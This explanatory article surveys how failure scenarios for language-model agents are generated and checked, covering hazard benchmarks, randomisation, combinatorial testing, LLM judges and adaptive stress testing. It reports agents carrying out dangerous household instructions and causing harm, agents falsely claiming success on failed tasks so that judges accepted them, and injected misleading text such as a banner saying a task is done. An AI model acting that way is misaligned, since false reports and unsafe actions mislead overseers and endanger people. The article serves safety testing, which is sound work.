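# Automatically generated failure scenarios and training curricula for language-model agents in safety-critical settings

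## Why is a hand-written list of test scenarios not enough?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as words. It receives a goal and works towards it using tools or machines. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop of perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, and warns that a minor error early in the loop can grow into a serious action later. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent that controls a robot arm, a patient record or a valve may do damage before anyone reads its output.

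Developers therefore want to see how such agents fail before a failure causes harm. Traditionally, they write down difficult situations and test the agent in them one by one. Automatic scenario generation automates part of this work by using a program to produce the situations, run the agent in them and record what goes wrong. Some projects then use those failures as training material.

Suppose a household robot is told to "put the cup on the table." The tested agent chooses the robot's movements. It is tested in a simulator, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns their consequences in a simulated world. A scenario is one complete test situation, including the starting state of the kitchen, the instruction, and whatever happens while the robot works, such as a child running past. Parameters are the settings a tester can vary, such as the lighting, the weight of the cup, and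 the wording of the instruction. A failure check decides whether the run ended in failure, for example because the cup touched the floor.

An agent's account of what it would do is a poor guide to how it acts, although asking takes much less work than testing. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, placed twelve agents in a simulated household and gave them instructions that were dangerous in that scene, such as "close the microwave" with a cat in the path of the door. When asked only whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve agents answered yes for more than 87% of the instructions. When the same agents controlled a robot, only two refused in more than 70% of runs. Across all twelve agents, 37.4% of runs ended in harm.

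### What a hand-written list does well

The test set in that experiment, LBJ-Bench, is a good hand-written list. Its 91 hazardous scenes are based on documents about real dangers in the home: a British system for rating housing hazards, an international guide to child safety in products, and consumer surveys about insurance claims and household accidents. The researchers collected 57 candidate hazards, merged duplicates, dropped those that a robot could not cause or their simulator could not represent, and kept 17. An inspector can trace why any scene was included.

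Each scene also starts from a fixed state, so two agents face the same kitchen and a developer can rerun a scene after fixing a fault. Twelve further scenes involve similar actions with nothing at risk, which helps to separate careful agents from incapable ones. Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in only 2.9% of the hazardous runs, but in 93.8% of them it neither caused harm nor refused on safety grounds, mostly because it could not do the task.

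A list built from accident records can direct attention to hazards that look dull. In the poisoning runs, agents were told to put a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product next to food or within reach of a baby or a kitten. They mentioned the hazard in only 7.8% of these runs and caused harm in 61.1%, compared with 8.6% in the electrical scenes.

But in all 91 scenes, the hazard is present from the start and visible from the main camera. No one walks in or bumps the table partway through. A hand-written list is limited to scenarios that its writers thought of and their tools could show.

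### How the number of situations grows

Suppose that the robot may have to handle 20 objects, with 6 possible actions, 10 placements, 5 lighting conditions and 8 things that people nearby might be doing. One choice of each gives

20 × 6 × 10 × 5 × 8 = 48,000 situations.

At one minute per run, a single simulator would need 33 days to try all 48,000 situations. Order matters too, because a spill during one task can cause a fall during the next. There are 48,000², or about 2.3 billion, ordered pairs of situations, and testing them at a minute per pair would take nearly 4,400 years. Running simulators in parallel would shorten this, but each new parameter multiplies the number of situations. Adding ten values for the friction of the table would raise the count to 480,000 situations and about 230 billion pairs.

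Most of these situations are harmless. In *Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios*, Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) argue that the dangerous ones often involve unlikely combinations of conditions. In their example, a cup falls when the robot slightly misjudges the edge of the table, the surface is slippery and somebody bumps into it. If, to use invented figures, these conditions occurred independently in 1 of 100, 1 of 50 and 1 of 200 placements, they would coincide once in a million placements. A robot that puts down ten cups a day would meet the combination about once in 270 years, while 100,000 such robots would together meet it about once a day.

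Some measurements support the idea that difficulties compound. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a robot model 2,000 times under each of several altered conditions. It completed 71.75% of tasks when they changed the layout of the objects and 57.3% when they moved the camera. With both changes it completed 35.95%, below the 41% predicted by multiplying the two separate rates. Of the 15 pairs of changes they tested, 12 showed statistically significant interactions. However, the study counted a run as a failure when the robot didn't finish the task, not when it caused an injury.

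Experience with ordinary software, however, favors a compact, systematic list. The US standards agency NIST (2016) reported that one or two parameters cause most software failures, that few failures need three or more, and that no failure it knew of had needed more than six. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites analyses of fault reports in which tests of every pair of parameter values would have detected over 70% of faults, and tests of every triple about 90%. In the kitchen, covering every pair of values takes at least 200 scenarios, because each of the 20 objects must appear in each of the 10 placements. Covering every triple takes at least 1,600, which is still far below 48,000.

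Testing triples would catch even the falling cup if the list had parameters for the robot's error about the edge, the slipperiness of the surface and the bump. The five parameters above include only the bump, under human behaviour. The method's main weakness is that it covers only the parameters and values that somebody has chosen. If the list has only "centre" and "edge" as placements, no test will cover a cup that overhangs by two centimetres. A language-model agent may also pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next, so running each combination once is weaker evidence than it would be for a payroll program.

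### Simulators and what they leave out

A physical simulator calculates consequences from laws of motion. LBJ-Bench runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how bodies move and touch. The equivalent for a power station or a chemical works is a plant model, a set of equations for temperatures, pressures and flows that responds when an operator closes a valve. A big advantage of such models is that the tester doesn't have to script the outcome. If a robot pushes a cup far enough, the cup falls. But the models can only produce effects that their equations cover. Objects in LBJ-Bench are rigid and have no temperature, contents or damage, so a cup can fall but cannot break, and "fire" means that a tissue box rests on a lit burner. Chang and colleagues therefore had to drop gas leaks and burning clothes from their list.

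For agents that work with records, the simulator is usually a small software environment with a database and a set of tools that the agent can call to use it. Testers can read every record before and after a run and then reset everything. This precision depends on the tools working as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined 34 tools for changing records, drawn from four benchmarks, and confirmed defects in seven. In a simulated telephone company, the description of one tool allows extra data only for active lines, but the programmers had disabled the code that enforces this rule. As a result, a suspended line received 40 gigabytes of data and its owner was billed $80.

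A test can have a defect that running it more often will not reveal, because the defect is the same every time. In MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system, an agent that submits a valid entry receives a message that the system accepted and executed the request. No code makes the entry, yet the benchmark's failure check accepts the message as evidence that it was made. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. Such faults are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with the validity of outcome checks in seven.

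The easiest simulator to set up is another language model that invents the tools' replies. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) prompts a small model to check whether a tool call is well formed, write either a realistic result or an error message, and grade the call −1, 0 or 1. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), the model also plays the human user. Developers can produce new environments quickly because they don't have to build a database.

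These simulators do not keep track of records reliably. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the stored records, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and the resulting changes to the records. When the call should change nothing, the models were right at least 99% of the time. When it should change something, the best model was right in 23% of cases and the worst in 10%. For four of the models, in 50–64% of the failures that involved three or more changes, the reply exactly matched the real tool's even though the records were wrong, so an agent would see no sign of the error. Some of the errors come from fields such as clock times, which a model cannot predict without running the code. The models also answered without their step-by-step reasoning modes, and stronger models have appeared since, so the exact percentages will change.

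### Deciding what counts as a failure

The most direct way to detect failure is to check the simulator's state. After every step, LBJ-Bench compares the scene with a harm condition, and it records harm even if the agent stops or refuses a moment later. When Chang and colleagues tested this check with the robot motionless, it recorded no harm in any scene. When they forced the instructed outcome, it recorded harm in all 91 hazardous scenes and none of the 12 safe ones. People who watched 100 sampled runs agreed with the check on 98.

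A state check misses any harm for which nobody wrote a condition. If it tests only whether a cup is on the floor, it will pass a robot that saves the cup and knocks over a candle. A check that covers only the final state will also miss a near collision that leaves no trace.

An even simpler check compares the agent's result with a stored correct answer. This check can reject a good solution that its author did not foresee. It can also accept a correct result that the agent reached dangerously, such as when a robot arm puts a cup in the right place but sweeps past a child's face on the way.

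Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. They found no errors among 24 verdicts based on business records, but an error rate of 17.5% for a benchmark that inspects the final state of a computer. Two benchmarks that rely on matching answers each had an error rate of 21.7%, one because its check rejected acceptable answers and the other because dead search engines and anti-bot tests had made tasks impossible. The samples per benchmark are small, and because the audit covered only recorded failures, it gives no estimate of false passes, which are the more dangerous error in safety work. Repeating a check will not expose false passes either. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a fixed rule has no second rater who might disagree with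 it, so it can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong.

Testers use a language-model judge for questions with no fixed answer, such as whether the robot gave a child a clear warning. The judge reads the record of a run and returns a verdict. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared such judges with human labels on 931 runs of phone-operating agents. The judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of the runs, depending on the method and the model. People also found some of the runs hard to judge, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels before they discussed their differences.

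How well a judge detects faults depends heavily on how much of the run it is shown. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge shown only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because the text was the same. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

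That result is encouraging, but it comes from a tidy, scripted setting. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge with the full transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations that rule-based checks had caught, and it still missed all 12 when given the system's logs as well. Judges can also accept an agent's false claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that in some customer-service environments the agent claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs, and that judges appeared to rely on the confident closing language. The sensible approach, which *Claw-Eval* also recommends, is to use rules for every harm that can be defined exactly and a judge for the rest.

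### Testing, risk estimation and training

Testers look for failures, and a real failure is worth finding even in an odd scenario. A tester who suspects that an agent has trouble with cups near the edge of a table is therefore right to put most of the cups there. But the failure rate then depends on the tester's choices as well as the agent's behaviour. Every scene behind the 37.4% harm rate in LBJ-Bench is hazardous by design, so that figure is not the chance that a robot will hurt someone at home.

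Risk estimation asks how often failures will happen in use. For that, each scenario needs a weight:

risk = the sum, over all scenarios, of (how often the scenario occurs) × (how often the agent fails in it).

A hand-written list of test scenarios rarely records how often each one occurs, which testers need to know to compare their risks. Suppose an agent fails half the time in a situation that arises in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and 1% of the time in a situation that arises in 1 of 5. The first adds 0.00005 to the risk of failure per task and the second adds 0.002, forty times as much. Even if the list included frequencies, testers would still have to show statistically, from a limited number of runs, that a failure is rare.

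A short list of scenarios works worst for training, where the aim is to remove failures. An agent that practises on the test scenes may simply memorise them, and they then measure very little. Chang and colleagues therefore built separate training scenes, all without hazards, for robot models that turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. After practice on these scenes, one model, π0.5, caused harm in 34.6% of hazardous runs, up from 19.0%. The training had made it better at carrying out instructions but included none that it should not carry out. Training scenarios need to include dangerous cases, in enough variety that the agent cannot memorise them. They also need a reliable check for failure, because when a judge supplies the reward, any mistakes it makes are trained into the agent. In training experiments by Wang and colleagues, more accurate judges produced better agents.

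## What does random variation of a simulator reveal, and what does it miss?

A program can turn one hand-written scenario into thousands by changing the simulator's settings at random. Testers call this parameter randomisation. For the household robot that puts a cup on a table, it works as follows:

1. Choose the parameters to vary, such as the lighting, the weight of the cup and the friction of the table.
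2. Give each parameter a range and a distribution, which sets how often each value comes up. The cup might weigh anything from 150 to 450 grams, with every weight equally likely, while the kitchen is dark in one run in ten.
3. Draw a value for every parameter. Save the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices, so that anyone can repeat the draw.
4. Reset the simulator to a clean starting state and apply the values.
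5. Run the agent until it finishes or its time runs out.
6. Record the values, the agent's actions and the verdict of the failure check, then return to step 3.

If the distribution in step 2 matches the conditions in real kitchens, the share of failed runs estimates how often the robot will fail there. For example, 200 failures in 10,000 runs would suggest a failure rate of 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. That margin doesn't depend on how many parameters the tester varies, whereas testing every combination would take more runs with each added parameter. If the tester makes all values equally likely instead, unusual conditions get more runs, but the failure rate no longer estimates how often the robot would fail in real kitchens.

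### Origins in robotics

The method comes from robotics, where engineers call it domain randomisation and use it mainly for training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to train a vision system only on simulated pictures and have it work on a real robot. For each picture, they randomised the colours and patterns of every surface, the lights, and the camera position within a 10 by 5 by 10 centimetre box, and added up to ten irrelevant objects to the table. They didn't try to make the pictures realistic, because they reasoned that if the simulation varied enough, the real world might look like just one more variation.

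The system located simple objects in real photographs to within 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials. The choice of parameters strongly affected accuracy. When the researchers left the irrelevant objects out of training, the average error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, but leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

The ranges over which the simulator varies need similar care. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually first build and calibrate a simulator close to the real machine, so that random versions of it cover the variation they will meet in reality. Training on these random versions is the simplest curriculum, since the scenarios come in no particular order. Testers draw scenarios the same way but leave the agent unchanged.

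### Changing the look and content of apps

Agents that use a screen constantly encounter calendars and shops that differ in design and content. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six small working apps: a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list, a map, a shop and a code editor. Text files set each app's colours, fonts and content, so a tester can generate thousands of versions. The failure check covers the complete state of the apps, so an agent that adds the right calendar entry but deletes another one fails.

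For their main experiment, the researchers picked eight versions by hand rather than at random: the default, a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read font, German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, and adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task is complete. Seven agents attempted fifteen simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs.

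The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 4% to 63% across versions, or from 2% to 29% when tasks it failed in every version are included. Stronger agents varied less, with GPT-4o averaging between 78% and 84% and Claude Sonnet 4 between 69% and 82%. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 forwarded a message correctly in only 20% of runs with the dark theme, compared with 100% with long descriptions. Both rates come from few runs, so chance may explain part of the gap. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better on tasks this simple.

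A change that hurts one agent may help another. German text cut Kimi-VL's success rate from 21% to 2% but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 75% to 82%. The dark theme cut the success rate of UI-TARS, an agent that sees only screenshots, from 41% to 5%. UI-TARS opened an app irrelevant to the task 50% of the time with the dark theme and 5% of the time with the default, which gives some idea of how it went wrong.

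To separate such effects from an agent's ordinary inconsistency, testers have to repeat each task within each version. Suppose that a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and that an agent succeeds in 90% of runs in one version and 10% in another. The variance of its scores within each version is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Over both versions together it succeeds half the time, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference comes from the change of version:

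0.25 (total) = 0.09 (within versions) + 0.16 (between versions).

A tester who had only the first version would report a fairly dependable agent. Ullrich and colleagues found that for Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, the overall standard deviation was more than twice the standard deviation within a fixed version. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so by the arithmetic above, the choice of version accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variance or more. Testers need many repeats to make this comparison, because an agent that succeeds half the time in every version will still score 0% or 100% in a quarter of batches of three runs.

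### Changing the wording of an instruction

Testers can also vary the wording of an instruction while keeping everything else fixed. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested LMDrive and BEVDriver, two agents that drive a simulated car by following written directions. For each route, it fixed the map, weather, traffic density and random seed, then ran the original directions followed by 32 rewritten sets, eight of each of four kinds. For example, "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" became "Just up ahead, take a left" (a paraphrase), "Make a turn up ahead" (vague), a version with typing errors, or "Ignore the navigation and turn right" (misleading).

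The table gives the average driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Higher scores are better. The full routes are longer and more complex than the short ones.

| Directions | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
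| Paraphrased | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| With typing errors | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

On short routes, paraphrasing the directions lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points, although a human driver would have done the same thing with either wording. On the full routes, typing errors introduced with the researchers' fixed templates raised its score by 9 points, while those introduced by GPT-4o lowered it by 5. Since a typing error adds no useful information, the increase looks like instability rather than skill. The published averages have no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

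Failures on the vague and misleading directions are harder to interpret. Given "Make a turn up ahead" at a crossroads, even a careful human wouldn't know which way to go. The misleading directions replace the original ones, so an agent that follows them fails even though it has no other information about the intended route. Automatic variation therefore needs a validity constraint, which keeps each generated scenario possible, solvable and faithful to the original task. Of the four kinds of variation, paraphrases and typing errors meet this constraint best, so failures on them are better evidence of a weakness in the agents.

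The experiment also shows how a safety measure can mislead. With paraphrased directions on the full routes, BEVDriver's infraction score improved from 0.82 to 0.96, which means fewer penalties. But BEVDriver completed only 45% of the route on average, down from 60%, and a car that covers less road has fewer chances to break the rules.

### Adding noise to users and tools

Agents that work with records depend on customers, who may contradict themselves, and databases, which may time out. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) added both kinds of problem to existing tests and ran 24 models on them. The simulated users gave vague or contradictory instructions, added irrelevant details, changed the subject and tested the limits of the agent's knowledge. The tools failed, or returned replies that were cut short, wrong, misleading or so padded that the answer was hard to find.

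Noise lowered success by an average of 20.8% relative to the clean tests, and noise in the tools did more damage than noise from users. On a set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time without noise, 72% with noisy users and 61% with noisy tools. The researchers' plausible explanation is that a language model can often guess the meaning of an unclear customer request, but not the contents of a record that the tool failed to return. For most of the models they checked, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise at the beginning or end.

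A language model writes this noise, so it isn't strictly random. The researchers tuned that model's instructions to do as much damage as possible to one agent, OpenAI's o3, while keeping every task solvable. They then used the same instructions to generate noise for all 24 models. The 20.8% therefore measures how agents cope with difficult noise, and probably overstates the effect of everyday faults. The tuning doesn't seem to have disadvantaged o3 in particular. With noisy tools on the customer-service tasks, its success fell from 70% to 57%, the smallest proportional drop of any model. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) is closer to random sampling. Its tools fail with set probabilities, following patterns of real failures, across 5,040 tasks.

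Even when the fault is fixed, the evidence an agent sees can vary because the agent chooses where to look next. In an *SSCBench* experiment (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an airline's booking tool reported a successful change but left the reservation as it was. An agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, but in only 17 of those 101 had they seen the unchanged reservation before first using the false information. Timing also varied when runs were repeated with the same agent and fault. In 11 of 89 sets of repeated runs, the agent saw the contrary evidence before using the false information in some runs, and afterwards or not at all in others. A single failure rate for "false success messages" therefore combines failures to act on available evidence with failures that happened before the agent had seen any.

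### Why rare combinations escape

Random sampling is good at finding common failures. If a failure occurs in one run in 1,000, a batch of 10,000 runs will almost certainly include it. The method does much worse when a failure needs several conditions at once.

Suppose that a robot drops the cup only when the kitchen is dark, the table is slippery, the cup is heavy, the camera image arrives late and somebody bumps the table. If each condition is present in one run in ten, independently of the others, all five coincide with probability

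0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000 runs on average. A batch of 10,000 runs would contain roughly the following:

| Conditions present | Expected number of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 5,905 |
| One | 3,281 |
| Two | 729 |
| Three | 81 |
| Four | 4.5 |
| All five | 0.1 |

About 92% of the runs contain one condition or none. The chance that the batch misses the full combination is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing the combination at least once, the tester needs about 300,000 runs, which would take one simulator 208 days at a minute per run. If the robot drops the cup only half the time when all five conditions are present, the tester needs twice as many runs for the same chance of seeing a drop.

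One remedy is to make the conditions more common in the simulator than in life. If each is present in half the runs, all five coincide in one run out of 32, or about 312 times in 10,000. To estimate the real failure rate, the tester must then give each of those runs a very small weight. This works well when the tester already suspects these five conditions. If the tester suspects fifty, an average run would contain 25 of them, and the robot might fail for reasons that would never arise in a real kitchen. A guided search, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one, can also reach rare combinations sooner.

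The calculation also assumes that the conditions are independent, but real conditions often occur together. A storm can bring darkness, a wet road and heavy traffic. If each of these occurred one day in ten, always on the same days, a car would meet all three on one day in ten, but a simulator that drew them separately would produce the combination only once in 1,000 runs. It would also produce unrealistic combinations, such as snow on a hot day, which a validity constraint has to remove.

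### Testing every pair of values

Instead of drawing settings at random, a tester can use pairwise combination testing, the systematic method of covering every pair of parameter values. Consider an app with a light or dark theme, English or German text, and short or long descriptions. It has eight possible versions, but four are enough to cover every pair:

| Run | Theme | Language | Descriptions |
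|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | English | Short |
| 2 | Light | German | Long |
| 3 | Dark | English | Long |
| 4 | Dark | German | Short |

The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with four values each have 4^10 = 1,048,576 settings. They form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 pairs of values to cover. One run covers 45 of these, so at least 16 runs are needed. A few dozen are enough, because the chapter *Combinatorial Testing* gives 45 runs for the larger problem of 20 parameters with five values each. For the ten-parameter problem, 45 random runs would leave about 39 of the 720 pairs of values untested on average.

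OpenApps reports a failure that this method is well suited to find. With the default theme, UI-TARS succeeded more often as the screen resolution rose, from 48% to 63% to 69%. With the dark theme, its success rates at the same three resolutions were 47%, 61% and 6%. The dark theme had little effect except at the highest resolution, so a tester who tried it only at that resolution would blame the theme alone, and would miss the problem by trying only the lower two.

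Pairwise testing can miss any failure that occurs only when three or more particular values are combined. In the small example above, no run combines the dark theme, German text and long descriptions. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives the example of a web server in which a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40% of failures and a combination of two parameters caused another 30%. A pairwise test set could therefore miss the remaining 30%.

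Covering larger combinations takes more runs. With four values per parameter, covering every combination of values for each group of three parameters takes at least 64 runs, and for each group of five at least 1,024. A set of 45 runs can include no more than 4.4% of the value combinations for any five parameters. A tester who knows which conditions matter needs fewer runs. The five conditions behind the dropped cup, each either present or absent, have 32 combinations, so 32 runs would try them all.

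The share of runs that fail is not an estimate of risk, however many combinations the tester runs. A set of starting conditions also leaves out the timing of events unless the tester makes timing a parameter. For example, a test set in which the database always fails at the start of a task will miss harm that occurs only when it fails halfway through.

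## How can a search find rare failures faster than chance?

In a guided search, even a safe run helps to choose the next one, because it can show how close the agent came to failing. Suppose a tester suspects fifty conditions, and the household robot drops the cup only when a particular five of them coincide. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five conditions from fifty. But if the simulator also records how near the cup came to the edge of the table, and each of the five conditions brings it a little nearer, the tester can find them one at a time. Trying each condition alone takes 50 runs. The tester then leaves the most harmful one switched on and tries the other 49, and so on:

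50 + 49 + 48 + 47 + 46 = 240 runs.

The shortcut fails when two conditions cause harm only in combination, because neither looks dangerous alone. Practical search methods therefore follow promising hints but also try scenarios without them. The algorithm that chooses which scenarios to try is called the searcher.

### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, the searcher intervenes throughout a run, so it can control when things go wrong as well as what goes wrong. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a series of decisions:

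1. The simulator starts from a fixed state.
2. The searcher picks a disturbance, which is anything outside the agent's control that can vary, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a movement by somebody nearby.
3. The simulator calculates how probable that disturbance is in the current state, applies it and lets the agent respond.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the agent fails or time runs out.
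5. The searcher receives a score for the run and uses it to choose disturbances for the next.

Call the state at step t s_t, the disturbance x_t, and its probability p(x_t | s_t). The score has three parts:

- Each disturbance adds log p(x_t | s_t). This is zero for a certain event and more negative for a less likely one.
- A run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus.
- A run that ends without failure loses d, a measure of how far it was from failing.

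Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the bonus is large enough, the best score therefore goes to the sequence of disturbances that solves this problem:

maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), on condition that the run ends in failure at step T.

Three possible runs of the household robot show how the scoring works. In the first, the cup falls after a single event with a probability of one in a million, such as a ceiling tile landing on the robot's arm. In the second, it falls after three events, each with a probability of one in ten. In the third, nothing unusual happens and the cup stops 5 cm from the edge, so the run loses one point for each centimetre.

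| Run | Probability | Sum of logs | Score with no bonus | Score with a bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very rare event, cup falls | 0.000001 | −13.8 | −13.8 | 86.2 |
| Three fairly rare events, cup falls | 0.001 | −6.9 | −6.9 | 93.1 |
| Nothing unusual, cup stays on the table | about 1 | about 0 | −5 | −5 |

The run with three events is a thousand times as probable as the run with one, so it scores higher. Without the bonus, the harmless run would score highest, and the searcher would learn to produce near misses.

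A strong incentive to reach failure can also lead a search to less likely failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, which is not a language model. Their search added errors to the truck's estimate of the position of a vehicle merging in front of it. When they raised the penalty for ending without a collision from 500 to 10,000, the share of runs that ended in a collision rose, unevenly, from 45% to 96%, but the position errors in those runs became far less likely.

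Lee and colleagues search for the most likely failure because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the agent's lane too late for any driver to avoid a crash. A search rewarded only for crashes might produce this one repeatedly, and the developer would learn nothing about the agent from it.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that the likeliest failure sets a ceiling on the probability of any other sequence of events that ends in failure. This ceiling applies to each sequence separately, not to their total. If the likeliest sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another kind of accident can happen in fifty ways with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the second kind is five times as common. The ceiling also depends on using the right probabilities and finding the sequence that is actually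 likeliest. Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can settle on a failure that is only the likeliest among similar ones.

### Near collisions between aircraft

The method's best-known early use was in aviation. Large aircraft carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby traffic and instructs them to climb, descend or hold their altitude. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of its successor, ACAS X, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

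The researchers received ACAS X as a compiled program, so they could not see or set its internal state. They therefore had the searcher choose a random seed for each step, which determined how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The searcher could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. Simulators still differ in how much of their internal state the searcher can see, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) divides adaptive stress testing into two types on that basis.

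The searcher used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. It treats each choice of seed as a branch of a tree. On each pass, the searcher follows existing branches, adds a new one, and finishes the flight with random seeds. It then updates the score of every branch it used. To decide which branch to follow, it picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n),

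where Q is the branch's average score so far, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of times the searcher has taken this branch, and c sets how strongly it favours unfamiliar branches. After 100 visits to a fork, a branch tried 50 times gets an extra 0.3c and a branch tried twice gets 1.5c. A rarely tried branch therefore gets another chance even if its first results were poor.

With up to 2,000 passes per encounter, the search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison that gave both methods the same computing time, random sampling found none. The 18% rate is a poor guide to ordinary flying, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a conflict.

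Many of these failures depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb. The pilot was then below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. Other failures required manoeuvres that real pilots hardly ever make, such as first flying in the opposite direction to the instruction. Lee and colleagues point out that sudden, aggressive manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than in their model, partly because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots more careful.

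Encounters between three aircraft produced near collisions in 25 of 100 cases. In some, all three received conflicting messages and the same vertical instruction, so they drew closer without separating in altitude. The ACAS X developers recognised this as a known weakness of coordinating aircraft in pairs. The search found it without prior information about it, which is good evidence that the method can find real design faults.

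### Searching for differences between two systems

A developer replacing one system with another also wants to know whether the new one fails where the old one was safe. Differential stress testing runs both systems in parallel with the same seeds. The searcher gains points when the new system fails and loses them when the old one does. It also scores higher the closer the new system comes to failure and the further the old one stays from it. The score includes the log-probabilities of both runs, so more likely differences still rank higher.

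Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions for cases in which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not, and kept the ten best flights from each position. These 27,000 flights included 28 such cases, from 10 starting positions. With the roles reversed, they found 39 cases from 22 starting positions. These figures agree in direction with large simulation studies in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%, but they don't measure how much safer ACAS X is.

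The 28 cases also revealed a disadvantage of ACAS X, the safer system. It tends to alert pilots later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly. This disadvantage would not be visible in an average over all flights. A developer updating a language-model agent could use the same approach to find tasks that the previous version handled safely and the new one does not.

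The system used for comparison can also be a planner that searches for any successful solution. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses one to separate an agent's mistakes from impossible scenarios. If the planner finds a solution, the agent is at fault, and if it shows that no solution exists, the scenario breaks the validity constraint. The planner must be fast, because the failure remains unexplained if it runs out of time. When the study compared planners, it limited each to 30 minutes per scenario.

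### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A search that relies on near misses needs a way to measure them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had no such measure. They knew only whether a run had ended in failure, and their agents rarely failed. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After just under 300,000 training runs, a typical version fell about once in 110,000 runs. Testing it for as many runs as it was trained would have produced only two or three falls, far too few to learn a pattern from.

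However, earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, and the researchers already had records of those falls. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting pose and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of random starting poses, used the network to pick the one most likely to cause a fall, and ran the agent from that pose. They repeated this with new batches until the agent fell. The method saves time because a prediction takes much less computation than a run.

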